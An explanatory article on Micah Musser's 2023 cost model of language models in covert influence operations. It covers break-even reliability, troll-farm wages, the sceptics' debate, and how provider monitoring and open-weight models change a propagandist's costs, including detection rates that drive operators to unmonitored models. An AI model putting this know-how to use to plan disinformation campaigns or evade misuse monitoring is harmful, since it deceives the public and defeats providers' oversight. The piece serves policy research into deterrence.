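# Micah Musser's 2023 cost model of language models for influence operations

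## Before August 2023: would language models save propagandists money?

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. Governments, political factions and firms for hire run these operations, now mostly on social media, and until recently people wrote most of the posts. Language models are programs that learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, which enables them to write. They could replace those writers, or at least do some of their work, and researchers argued for about three years over whether this would save any money.

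Micah Musser tried to settle the question with a mathematical model in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). He worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and had co-written its 2021 report *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, on how language models could change disinformation. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark study, treats that report as foundational and borrows its list of six disinformation tasks that a model might help with.

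### What an operation spends money on

The definition above comes from *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), a report that Musser and other researchers from CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory published in January 2023. It applies whether or not the message is true and no matter who sends it, so a government that spreads accurate stories through invented local citizens is running an influence operation. Some operations are meant to persuade, some to rouse people who already agree, and some only to crowd out an awkward story. For the last kind, the quality of any single post hardly matters.

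The paid writers mostly produce short comments in someone else's voice. Staff of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the best-known Russian troll farm, posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists. The work takes some skill, because a misused idiom, or a backtick where a native speaker would type an apostrophe, can expose a persona. Writers may also have to meet high quotas. In 2022 a reporter for the St Petersburg publication *Fontanka* passed a job interview at Cyber Front Z, an outfit with apparent links to the IRA, and learned that employees had to write 200 comments per shift. Some operations also need longer pieces. Russian military intelligence ran a fake news site, the Inside Syria Media Center, which collapsed after an editor who had received one of its articles noticed that its invented journalists were plagiarising one another.

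Text is only one of an influence operation's expenses. An operation also needs enough accounts to fake popularity, a way to get its posts to its target audience, and a way to keep its accounts from being removed. Meta and Twitter removed well over a hundred operations between 2016 and the start of 2023, and many bot networks were exposed by "copypasta", the same wording pasted across dozens of accounts. Some well-resourced states responded by moving to fewer, more carefully developed personas. Each of these takes more labour, which is lost if the account is taken down, so propagandists who expect to lose their accounts may not develop them as carefully.

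### The 2020 workshop and a first inequality

The dispute over cost goes back at least to October 14, 2020, a few months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, then one of the largest publicly described language models. Researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss it under a rule that kept speakers anonymous. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises the discussion. One participant doubted that the disinformation risk was large, since photography and Photoshop had prompted similar fears and had left the public more wary. Another view was that human labour might remain the cheaper way to produce disinformation even if automation worked. Others thought automation would be much cheaper than training and paying people. Nobody had figures, and the participants agreed that somebody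 should study the economics. Tamkin and colleagues' closing list of research problems includes how cost-effective misuse would be, and how much skill it would take, compared with other ways of reaching the same goal.

Little work followed. Musser knew of only one earlier public attempt to model an operator's choice, a 2022 lecture by Tim Hwang that dealt mainly with faked video and audio.

For text, the first answer was a short passage in the January 2023 report. Goldstein and colleagues compared two ways of producing *n* posts. In the first, people write everything. In the second, which Musser's paper calls a human-machine team, a model writes drafts and a person decides which to keep. Their calculation needs five quantities:

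- *w*, the hourly wage, which is the same for writing and for reviewing;
- *L<sub>h</sub>*, the number of posts a person can write in an hour;
- *L<sub>r</sub>*, the number of machine drafts a person can review in an hour;
- *c*, the cost of getting one draft out of the model, including a share of any money spent on building it;
- *p*, the share of drafts that the operation can use.

The human campaign costs the wage per post times the number of posts:

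$$\frac{n\,w}{L_h}$$

With the model, the operator has to generate more than *n* drafts, because some are useless. To end up with *n* usable posts at a success rate of *p*, the team needs *n/p* drafts, and each one costs *w/L<sub>r</sub>* in reviewing time plus *c* for the machine:

$$\frac{n}{p}\left(\frac{w}{L_r}+c\right)$$

Suppose the operator uses a model that somebody else has already built and released. Then *c* falls towards the price of the electricity, which is tiny next to wages, and dropping it leaves a simple condition. The machine route is cheaper whenever

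$$\frac{L_r}{L_h} > \frac{1}{p}$$

The left side is how many drafts a person can review in the time it takes to write one post. The right side is how many drafts the person must review, on average, to find a usable one. The report's example sets *p* at 20 percent, so a reviewer needs five drafts per usable post. If the reviewer can read more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post, the model saves money.

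In an invented example, a writer earns $5 an hour and produces ten posts an hour, so each post costs 50 cents. The same person might review fifty machine-written drafts an hour, at 10 cents each. If one draft in five is usable (*p* = 20 percent), a finished post again costs 50 cents. If *p* is 40 percent, it costs 25 cents. A machine charge of one cent per draft would add five cents to each finished post when *p* is 20 percent, because the operator also pays for the four rejected drafts.

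The condition no longer depends on the wage. Halving the pay in the example lowers the cost of both methods to 25 cents, so they remain tied. Cheap troll-farm labour therefore does not by itself make human writing cheaper than using a model, because low wages also reduce the cost of reviewing the model's output. Low pay shrinks the saving in dollars, but it reverses the result only where wages are so low, or the model so expensive, that *c* is no longer negligible. That could happen to an operator who trained a large model from scratch for one short campaign.

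The calculation was a sketch, and its two important inputs were assumptions. Goldstein and colleagues supposed that more than a fifth of drafts would be passably coherent and good enough for some, possibly unsophisticated, operations, but they had not measured this or timed anyone reviewing drafts. The calculation also left out the time spent writing prompts. They claimed only that language models were likely to be cost-effective for some campaigns, and referred readers to Musser's longer analysis, then still a working paper. Musser kept the structure but replaced the ratio *L<sub>r</sub>/L<sub>h</sub>* with a speed-up factor, α, that accounts for both prompting and reading time.

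### The sceptics: distribution is the bottleneck

Musser offers two possible reasons why people doubted that propagandists would gain from language models. A human still had to edit the drafts, and propaganda text was already extremely cheap. The inequality addresses the first doubt by including the editor's time as a term. It does less to address the second, which by 2023 had grown into a broader argument about what limits influence operations.

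In early 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and offered it to researchers on request, but within about a week someone had put it online for anyone to download. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) did not expect the surge of scams and disinformation that many experts predicted. They pointed out that models only slightly weaker had been freely available for years, and that apart from one research study, nobody had documented a malicious use of the kind people feared. They thought under-reporting was an unlikely explanation, because harmless or lazy misuse often came to light, such as students cheating on homework and the news site CNET publishing error-filled financial advice.

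Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation was that the cost of writing lies had never been the constraint, a point they took from the philosopher Seth Lazar. Lazar makes it in one sentence of a lecture handout, *Ethics for Generative Agents* (2023), and adds that society already needs remedies for disinformation, which will probably also work on disinformation written by machines. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that spam might work the same way. A spammer can write the email for nothing, and the hard part is finding the few people who will fall for it.

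The wage figures support the claim that human-written comments were cheap. Cyber Front Z offered the *Fontanka* reporter a job paying $1.41 to $2.78 an hour, by Musser's conversion. At 20 to 25 comments an hour, each comment cost between 6 and 14 cents, so if an operation fails at those prices, a shortage of comments is probably not the reason.

Other parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's case were weaker. They had supported the spam analogy with the argument, from a well-known paper, that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose to filter for gullible victims. They later added a note accepting an objection from Jenna Burrell, who had done years of on-the-ground research, that no evidence of that kind really supported this argument. When a colleague asked whether malicious users might simply be better at hiding, they replied that software could spot machine text fairly well in bulk, and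 that by the time an operator had evaded it, writing by hand might be cheaper. They gave no numbers for this claim about costs. They also said that they could be wrong, and that people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use stayed absent over the next few months. Such reports soon appeared. By April 2023, networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's stock refusal message, which Musser reads as a likely sign that someone had tried to automate them.

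The argument about distribution does not depend on that test. In June 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor restated it more sharply in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, a summary of a longer essay. They wrote that generative AI "merely gives bad actors a cost reduction, not new capabilities", and that the bottleneck had always been distribution. Sceptics who made this argument accepted that the models save money but denied that the saving would change much.

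Simon, Altay and Mercier published a fuller version, *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. They argued that extra misinformation spreads further only if it is scarce or if people want more than they can find. Neither condition holds, because misinformation is abundant and free, yet the average internet user consumes very little, and a small group of very active partisans consumes most of it. More posts would compete for the same limited attention, and better writing would make little difference because most people would never see it. On personalised messages, they made the same point as Narayanan and Kapoor, that the cost of reaching people "remains a bottleneck". They acknowledged that their evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies with strong news media.

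This argument works well for false news and its readers, but less well for influence operations. An operation does not need anyone to seek out its posts if it wants to bury a story under irrelevant chatter, or to make a fringe opinion look popular by having many separate voices repeat it. Gary Marcus, whom Narayanan and Kapoor had named in March 2023 as a likely opponent, has since argued in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* that a crowd of fake accounts can pass off a minority view as the majority's, because people look to their peers to learn what is normal. Lazar notes a related exception in his handout: one-to-one manipulation is expensive when real people have to do it, so cheaper text could change what an operator is able to attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves thought personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from these models.

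The sceptics have mostly held their position. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found 39 cases with deceptive intent in a database of AI use in that year's elections. They estimated that faking each one without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. This supports the sceptics on single images and recordings, but it is weak evidence about a campaign that needs a million different comments. Simon and Altay returned to the subject in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), warning that alarm about AI and elections could itself lower trust in democracy. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) differs from both camps, at least on deepfakes. It argues that influencers and political consultants use AI the way they do because they fear legal and reputational damage, and it treats social context as the main limit on reach, whereas Simon, Kapoor and their co-authors had stressed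 quality, cost and distribution.

### What Musser conceded

Musser concedes much to the sceptics. The paper covers only the cost of producing text, and Musser acknowledges in the introduction that for some operations this may be a smaller expense than maintaining fake accounts or finding the right channels. According to a footnote, the fixed costs of a campaign "may dwarf the actual content generation costs", because a large network of accounts is often more expensive to maintain than to fill with content. Musser also expects the difficulty of running such networks undetected to limit how far an operation can grow, however cheap its text becomes.

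The cost of accounts doesn't affect Musser's comparison, which concerns an existing propaganda outlet deciding whether to start using a language model. The outlet has already built its accounts and needs them whether people or a model write the posts. On the cost of the text itself, Musser finds that a model can save money once roughly a quarter of its drafts are usable, and that a highly reliable one could cut the cost by up to 70 percent. In CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists?*, a companion post for policymakers, Musser calls it "all but certain" that a well-run team using the models of 2023 would save money on content.

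Musser's cost model answers the 2020 workshop if its estimates hold, but it does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. If text accounts for a fifth of an operation's budget, cutting the cost of text by 70 percent lowers the whole budget by 14 percent, and the operation reaches no more people unless it can spend the savings on reach.

Cheaper text might also mean fewer lost accounts, because copypasta gets accounts caught and a model can word every post differently at almost no extra cost. Goldstein and colleagues expected this in January 2023, and *Generative Propaganda* reports that varying the wording this way now has a name, "AIPasta". Musser's equations leave this benefit out, and Musser says that they therefore probably understate the gain in quality. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) describes limits of cost, pace and iteration in human-run operations that AI can now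 overcome, and NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026) reports that adversaries deploy systems which adopt personas and mimic human behaviour. Where software runs the accounts as well as writing the posts, the cost of upkeep is no longer the same with and without AI, and the saving could be larger than a model of text alone would predict.

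## August 2023: when a reviewed machine draft costs less than a human post

Musser's comparison keeps the structure of the January 2023 calculation. A human post costs *w/L*, the hourly wage divided by the number of posts a writer produces in an hour. In a human-machine team, a worker prompts the model and reviews its drafts α times faster than they could write posts from scratch. The worker therefore reviews α*L* drafts an hour, at a labor cost of *w*/(α*L*) each. Running the language model adds an inference cost, *IC*, per draft.

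The reliability, *p*, is again the share of usable drafts, and Musser counts those that need only a light edit. Dividing the cost of a draft by *p* gives the cost of a usable post, so the team is cheaper, as Musser writes it, whenever

$$\frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L}+IC\right)<\frac{w}{L}$$

Solving for *p* gives the break-even reliability:

$$p>\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{IC\cdot L}{w}$$

The last term is the inference cost of one draft divided by the cost of a human post. When that ratio is small, the condition reduces to α > 1/*p*, the inequality Goldstein and colleagues had reached.

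### Musser's inputs

The wage and output figures come from press reports on Russian troll farms. The lowest wage, $1.41 an hour, is the low end of what Cyber Front Z offered. The highest, $9.53, comes from IRA job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 that offered 40,000 roubles a month. That salary converts to between $2.86 and $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars, because the rouble collapsed in late 2014 and Musser had to assume a working month of 160 to 240 hours. Output ranges from 5 posts an hour for IRA staff who managed Twitter accounts in 2014 to 25 for Cyber Front Z's commenters.

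Musser took inference costs from June 2023 price lists. OpenAI charged $0.00006 per token (a word or part of one) for GPT-4, then its strongest model, and Cohere, a smaller firm, charged $0.000015. A post of about 40 tokens therefore cost between $0.0006 and $0.0024. Musser raised the upper limit tenfold, to $0.024, to allow for operators who run a downloaded model on their own, less efficient hardware. The range for α, 2 to 10, comes from studies of programmers.

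Near the middle of these ranges, with *w* at $5.47, *L* at 15, α at 6 and *IC* at $0.012, a human post costs about 36 cents. A machine draft costs about 7 cents, of which 1 cent is for generation and 6 cents for review. Machine drafts therefore break even if about 20 percent (7/36) are usable. If three in four are usable, the team pays about 10 cents per usable post.

### Why the average is 25 percent

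Musser used Monte Carlo sampling rather than relying on the midpoints. The method involves drawing uncertain inputs at random many times to see the range of results. Musser drew 10,000 sets of inputs, treating every value within a range as equally likely, and got an average break-even reliability of 25 percent.

The average is higher than the midpoint result because slow reviewing raises the threshold more than fast reviewing lowers it. At least 50 percent of drafts must be usable at an α of 2, 17 percent at the midpoint of 6, and 10 percent at an α of 10. Over the whole range, 1/α averages 20 percent. Low wages similarly raise the average of the second term, because a cent of computing is a larger share of a 6-cent human post than of a one-dollar post. That term averages about 4 percent, against 3 percent at the midpoints, so the average threshold is a little under 25 percent.

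In 95 percent of the draws, break-even fell between 12 and 51 percent. For a campaign of ten million posts with *p* at 75 percent, the average saving was $3 million, with a 95 percent interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. These intervals come from the ranges Musser chose, not from observations of real operations, and different ranges would shift them.

The two results depend on different inputs. In the table, one input at a time varies from the bottom to the top of its range, while the others stay at their values in the worked example.

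| Input | Range | Break-even reliability | Saving on 10 million posts at *p* = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review speed-up, α | 2 to 10 | 53% to 13% | $1.1 million to $3.0 million |
| Wage, *w* | $1.41 to $9.53 | 29% to 19% | $0.6 million to $4.8 million |
| Posts per hour, *L* | 5 to 25 | 18% to 22% | $8.3 million to $1.5 million |
| Inference cost, *IC* | $0.0006 to $0.024 | 17% to 23% | $2.8 million to $2.5 million |

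Whether a language model saves money depends mostly on α, while the amount it saves depends more on what the human writers would have cost. Musser's own sensitivity analysis has the same pattern, and none of the paper's main results depends heavily on inference cost.

Ten million posts is a large campaign. Musser estimated from the size of Twitter's data releases that only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey exceeded that number in the activity Twitter exposed between October 2018 and December 2021. Russia, the source of the wage figures, had about five million posts. At that volume, the average saving would fall by half, to roughly $1.5 million over three years. The true volumes were probably higher, because Twitter released data only occasionally.

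### How fast can a person review a draft?

Musser called α one of the hardest inputs to estimate and had no measurement of it from propaganda writers. Studies of call-centre staff and other professionals found that language models saved time but did not report how many suggestions the workers rejected. Studies of code-completion tools provided a closer substitute. At Google, programmers using such a tool accepted a quarter of its suggestions and became 6 percent more efficient. If the work took 94 percent of its former time, then 1/(α*p*) is 0.94, and with an acceptance rate *p* of 0.25, α is about 4.3. A GitHub experiment with a larger time saving implied an α of at least 2.27, or 9 to 10.5 if its programmers accepted suggestions at the rates seen elsewhere.

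This method doesn't isolate how fast anyone reads a draft, because programmers also type code themselves between suggestions. Musser used a wide range to account for this uncertainty.

Counterspeech, the short replies that trained charity staff post in answer to hateful messages, offers a closer comparison. The replies are similar in length to a troll farm's comments. In *Empowering NGOs in Countering Online Hate Messages* (2021), staff took about eight minutes to write one from scratch. In *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech* (2020), Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini had such experts review replies written by GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The experts spent about 76 seconds on each and kept 45 percent. Dividing eight minutes by 76 seconds gives an α of about 6, in the middle of Musser's range, and the 45 percent kept gives a *p* well above break-even.

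Other counterspeech results are much less favourable. When staff in the 2021 study had a tool that suggested replies, they took about as long to edit a suggestion as to write a new reply. An α of 1 would put break-even above 100 percent, so the operator would lose money even if every draft were usable. Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, gave 23 experts replies drafted by GPT-4o mini. Forty percent needed no changes, but the experts still spent about eight minutes on each, because they also checked the claims against source documents and marked the supporting passages. A propagandist can skip the fact-checking, which probably makes reviewing much faster, but someone who rewrites most drafts to fit a persona may save little.

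*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured review time directly for longer work, testing models on professional tasks such as reports and spreadsheets. Experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a deliverable that would have taken a professional 404 minutes to produce, which puts α at 3.7 before counting time spent on prompts. One of the paper's cost formulas, for a worker who keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, has the same form as Musser's. Under that formula, a model saves time if experts prefer its work to a human's more than about 28 percent of the time. GPT-4o, at 12.5 percent, would more than double the time needed; o4-mini, at 29 percent, would roughly break even; and GPT-5, at 39 percent, would make the work 1.39 times faster.

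That is close to Musser's 25 percent, though tasks that take hours are weak evidence about comments that take three minutes. The experts also applied a stricter test than usability, since they often rated GPT-5's losing entries acceptable but weaker than the human version. The comparison confirms that review time limits the gain. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates from the same data that GPT-5 could speed up the work by at most 3.6 times if a person reviewed each output, even if every output were good.

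### How many drafts are usable?

Musser did not measure *p* but reported results for a range of values. Its value depends on both the task and the language model, so a model that writes good comments may still fail at news articles. The CSET companion post nevertheless argues that because ChatGPT reliably fooled people into thinking a human had written its text, existing models could probably offer propagandists large savings. But to be usable, a post must also make the operator's point and suit the account that publishes it.

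An experiment with GPT-3 provided an early figure for the second requirement. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles from covert Iranian and Russian campaigns and had GPT-3 write three new versions of each. Of the 18 versions, 16 (89 percent) made the intended claim. Musser cited this result from an early version of the study and called it a low threshold. The count excludes drafts the researchers had discarded as too short or too long.

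The researchers then surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. Among people who had read no article on a topic, 24.4 percent agreed with the propagandist's claim. Agreement was 47.4 percent among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent among those who read GPT-3's version. When a fluent English speaker improved the prompts and the researchers kept the best of the three drafts on each topic, agreement rose to 52.7 percent. Keeping one draft in three means a *p* of 33 percent, still above Musser's average break-even, so an operator this selective could save money if reviewing were fast enough. The researchers didn't time the reviewing, and they measured opinion after one reading of a full article, so their results don't establish *p* for a stream of short posts.

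Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, tested shorter text and more models. They gave 2,200 prompts to 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. The prompts asked for news article openings, fake account profiles, posts and replies for a British election operation. The researchers did not try to trick the models into complying, yet only three openly refused more than a tenth of the prompts in any category. Across all 13 models, somewhat under a third of responses were open refusals or evasive answers. The five oldest models produced most of the evasive and incoherent responses.

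A model's compliance rate is a rough upper limit on *p*, because an operator cannot use a refusal. For most of the newer models, that limit was far above 25 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the responses to measure compliance, and on a sample checked by hand it was right 86 percent of the time on the categories other than refusal.

The second half of the study asked 2,340 people in Britain to sort machine-written items from human-written ones. For nine of the 13 models, participants took the machine's text for human more than half the time on average, and Llama 3 reached 62 percent. These percentages are shares of guesses and can't be used as *p*. An item that 62 percent of readers take for human might be good enough for a throwaway account but too risky for a carefully built persona. Machine text also faced a harder test than it would in a social media feed, since participants knew they were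 looking for it and saw 15 items from the same model at each stage. However, the researchers made the test easier by choosing prompts that the models were unlikely to refuse.

Together these results make a *p* above 25 percent very likely for short political posts, even with models that are now several years old, but they don't establish Musser's illustrative figure of 75 percent. Musser notes in a footnote that *p* and α trade off. Careful prompting and editing make more drafts usable but slow the reviewer down, while quick yes-or-no decisions do the opposite. The calculations nevertheless combine a *p* of 75 percent with every α from 2 to 10. If an operator could reach 75 percent only by working at an α of 2, the saving in the worked example would fall from $2.7 million to $1.1 million, though the team would still cost less than human writers.

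### Cheaper computing, and no reviewer at all

Falling prices since 2023 affect the result less than review speed does. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a design for automating corporate computer systems, assumes an average price of €18 per million tokens across all models. At that rate, a 40-token draft costs less than a tenth of a euro cent. Break-even in the worked example drops from 20 percent to 17 percent, and the cost of a usable post at *p* = 75 percent falls from about 10 cents to 8. Even free computing would not lower break-even further, because the reviewer's time must still be paid for. With slower review, using GDPval's α of 3.7 in place of 6, break-even is 27 percent at the new price and a usable post costs 13 cents.

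Computing becomes a serious cost again if the software does more than write. The same budget allows at least 5,000 tokens for each event a system handles. If an operator's software used 5,000 tokens to read a conversation and plan a reply, each draft would cost about 9 euro cents, more than the human review, and break-even would rise above 40 percent. A cheaper language model would avoid much of this increase.

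Without a reviewer, each post costs only *IC*. Even Musser's highest inference cost, 2.4 cents, is below the lowest human cost of 6 cents, so full automation is cheaper than human writing for every combination of inputs. In the worked example, removing the reviewer cuts the cost of a post from 10 cents to about 1 cent, a smaller saving than switching from human writing to reviewed drafts, which cuts it from 36 cents to 10. The operator also publishes every bad draft, so Musser thought full automation unlikely for most campaigns in 2023 but workable for those meant only to distract. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) concludes that fully automated production is now within reach even with small models, based on how consistently they maintain an assigned persona. That test measures quality, and it supports dropping the reviewer only where a consistent persona is good enough.

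### What a human post really costs

Musser acknowledges that the figures for wages and output rest on a few reports, almost all of them Russian. As a rough check on the average of 44 cents per human post, Musser mentions the "50 cent army", Chinese commenters nicknamed for what they are supposedly paid per post. This check is weak because the political scientists Musser cites think most of these commenters are salaried officials. Williams and colleagues add the price of a Chinese content service, which charges about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words. They calculate that 300 such articles would cost $4,500, compared with 30 cents using Google's Gemini or $9 using Llama 3 on a rented machine. Their comparison leaves out human review, which would be the largest expense in Musser's version.

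Musser also draws troll-farm wages and output independently, even though each operation's figures belong together, so some draws pair the highest wage with the lowest output. Cyber Front Z reportedly combined low pay with a high quota, which works out to roughly 9 cents a comment. The 2014 report on the IRA implies better pay and far fewer tweets, or about 80 cents each. With α at 6 and *IC* at $0.012, the break-even *p* is 30 percent for Cyber Front Z and 18 percent for the older IRA operation. A language model also saves less money for an operation that already produces comments cheaply. At a *p* of 75 percent, it would save Cyber Front Z about $560,000 over ten million posts and the older IRA operation about $6 million.

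Pasted posts ("copypasta") cost almost nothing extra, so a constant cost per post may look too high. Musser replies that *w/L* comes from monthly pay and actual quotas, and so already includes any pasting the workers did. He is right about the human cost, but this makes α harder to interpret, because α compares reviewing with writing from scratch. If half of Cyber Front Z's comments were pasted, the average comment took much less time than an original one, and reviewing a draft could not be six times faster than that. Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, also pointed out to Musser that many of the Egyptian and Saudi tweets were automated postings from the Quran, and a language model would not make those cheaper.

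### Quality and mistakes

Few researchers have criticised the estimates in print. The most direct assessment is in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), co-written by Sayash Kapoor. The paper scores seven studies of AI misuse, including Musser's, on how fully they demonstrate an added risk. It credits Musser with identifying the threat and stating assumptions clearly. Its main criticism, a common one among sceptics, is that Musser does not account for demand, the effect on readers or the cost of distribution. It does not dispute any of the input ranges, and says that an incomplete score does not make a study's analysis wrong.

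The equations also have no term for quality, so Musser thinks they understate the appeal of language models. The GPT-3 experiment gives this some support, because readers rated the model's articles at least as well written and trustworthy as the original propaganda.

The model also has no term for a bad post that a hurried reviewer lets through. Lijo argues that checking less saves time, but that the damage from missed errors offsets part of the saving. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer that had been told drafts were ten times more accurate than they were checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It passed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true error rate. The same trade-off applies to a propagandist's team. In the worked example, at a *p* of 75 percent, the team saves 27 cents per post. If one published post in a hundred exposed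 the account behind it, that saving would cover the damage only if an account cost less than $27 to replace. A disposable account might well cost less, but a persona that took months to build would not.

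## The paper's second question: monitoring, open-weight models and custom training

The estimate of those savings assumes that nobody interferes with the operator. An API-accessible model stays on its owner's servers, so the owner can watch for misuse and cut the operator off. Owners can't do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it privately. Musser's second question was how much monitoring costs a propagandist, and how much of that cost remains when an open-weight model is available.

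### What each catch costs

Musser assumes that every draft, usable or not, has the same probability λ of alerting the owner. Each catch costs the operator a penalty *P*, and then the work goes on as before. The number of catches follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often a rare event happens over many independent chances. Over the *n/p* drafts behind *n* usable posts, the operator can expect λ*n/p* catches, so the expected cost of the campaign is

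$$\frac{n}{p}\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L}+IC+P\lambda\right)$$

Monitoring therefore in effect adds *P*λ to the cost of every draft. Musser sets *P* at between half an hour and two hours of a worker's wages, which averages $6.84, and thinks this may be too high because signing up again could be quick.

The table applies the formula to ten million posts, with *p* at 75 percent and every other input at its midpoint.

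| Detection rate per draft | Expected catches | Cost of the catches | Saving left, compared with human writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $0 | $2.7 million |
| 0.1% | 13,000 | $90,000 | $2.6 million |
| 1% | 133,000 | $910,000 | $1.8 million |
| 3% | 400,000 | $2.7 million | none |

Musser describes three phases. Below a detection rate of about 0.1 percent, monitoring barely changes the operator's costs. Between 0.1 and 1 percent, it adds a significant cost, which is roughly the same in dollars whether the language model is good or mediocre. Somewhere between 1 and 10 percent, monitoring cancels the savings from using the model, and the operator goes back to human writers. Better detection then adds no further cost, because there is no misuse left to detect. Deterring misuse of a more reliable model takes more monitoring, because the operator saves more by using it.

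With *p* at 75 percent and human writers as the only alternative, full deterrence requires a detection rate of about 4 percent on average, with a 95 percent interval of 0.9 to 12 percent. At the midpoints, it requires about 3 percent, or one catch every 34 drafts. At that rate, a worker with Cyber Front Z's quota of 200 comments a shift would lose access about eight times a shift. The rate has to be this high because each catch costs so little. CSET's companion post says a 10 percent detection rate could wipe out the saving but would be extremely hard to achieve in practice.

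### When the operator can download a model instead

Let *p*₁ be the reliability of the API-accessible model and *p*₂ that of the open-weight one. Musser assumes that both cost the same to run and at first ignores the cost of setting up the downloaded model. The operator stays with the monitored model as long as its usable posts are cheaper:

$$\frac{1}{p_1}\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L}+IC+P\lambda\right)<\frac{1}{p_2}\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L}+IC\right)$$

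Multiplying both sides by *p*₁ and moving the ordinary cost of a draft to the right gives

$$P\lambda<\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L}+IC\right)\frac{p_1-p_2}{p_2}$$

The left side is the cost that monitoring adds. The right side is the ordinary cost of a draft, multiplied by the percentage by which the monitored model is more reliable. The operator keeps using the monitored model only while getting caught costs less than the extra drafts that the less reliable model would waste.

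Suppose 75 percent of the monitored model's drafts are usable, compared with 70 percent of the open-weight model's. The monitored model is then about 7 percent more reliable, which is worth half a cent on a 7-cent draft. With *P* at $6.84, the surcharge reaches half a cent when λ is about 0.08 percent, or one catch every 1,300 drafts. If the operator can download a slightly worse model, monitoring therefore drives the operator away at a catch rate of 0.08 percent instead of 3 percent.

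This does little for the defender, because the operator only switches tools and still saves nearly as much money. The condition also applies only if both models are reliable enough to be cheaper than human writers. If the open-weight model is the better of the two, the operator downloads it whether or not anyone monitors the other. If it isn't reliable enough to break even, the operator's alternative is human writing, and the 3 percent threshold applies again.

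Charging for access raises the penalty for being detected, because the operator loses the fee along with the account. Musser compared the free version of ChatGPT in 2023 with the $20-a-month version, assuming the free one was 85 percent reliable and the paid one 100 percent. If the operator lost at least one account a month, the free version became the better choice once the detection rate passed 0.09 percent.

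### A published figure that does not fit the formula

For the same pair of models, at 75 and 70 percent, Musser reports that monitoring can add at most $740,000 (95 percent interval $44,000 to $3.0 million) to the cost of ten million posts, but the paper's equations give a much lower figure.

An operator who can switch will never pay more for catches than the better model is worth. At the midpoints, a usable post costs 9.7 cents with the monitored model and 10.4 cents with the open-weight one. The difference is 0.7 cents, or about $70,000 over ten million posts. In general, the limit is

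$$n\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L}+IC\right)\left(\frac{1}{p_2}-\frac{1}{p_1}\right)$$

This averages about $96,000 over Musser's input ranges. It reaches only about $930,000 even with the highest wage, the slowest writing and reviewing, and the most expensive computing. The top of the published interval is more than three times that, so unlucky sampling cannot explain the difference.

The formula does agree with an earlier example in the paper, in which both models are more than 50 percent reliable and the open-weight model performs 90 percent as well as the other. Musser puts the added cost in that example at under $250,000, and the formula gives an average of at most about $200,000.

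One possible explanation, though only a guess, is a missing division by *P*, which is needed to find the detection rate at which the operator switches. Omitting it and then multiplying by *P* as usual gives an average of about $760,000, close to the published number. These recalculations use the printed equations, not a run of the notebook in CSET's *Repository for A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*.

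If the lower figure is right, it strengthens Musser's conclusion that monitoring imposes little cost when a good open-weight model is available. In this example, monitoring would reduce the operator's saving by less than 3 percent, compared with about a quarter under the published figure.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In 2023 the best models were mostly closed. In its post, CSET therefore expected propagandists to try services like ChatGPT first, and suggested that a detection rate of about 1 percent might push them to open-weight models. By the formula, 1 percent is more than enough, because at the midpoints it would outweigh the advantage of a closed model nearly twice as reliable as the open-weight one.

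The gap between open-weight and closed models is now fairly small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best closed ones on general benchmarks. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity. Neither figure measures propaganda, and the gap is probably smaller for short political posts, because models from 2024 already wrote them convincingly. If 95 percent of a closed model's drafts were usable and 93 percent of an open-weight model's, an operator would switch to the open-weight model once monitoring caught about 0.02 percent of drafts, or one in every 4,300.

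*AI Propaganda factories with language models*, a King's College London study of small models on ordinary hardware, supports the same conclusion. It found that the persona assigned to a model affected the output more than the choice of model did. The study scored the text automatically, so it does not show how many drafts a propagandist would accept. But if the choice of model matters little, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are nearly equal, and almost any monitoring is enough to make an operator leave.

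Training a closed model to refuse such requests has a similar effect, because refusals lower *p*₁. Musser concludes that refusals and monitoring both help mainly where no rival open-weight model exists or where propagandists are slow to switch.

### What the penalty leaves out

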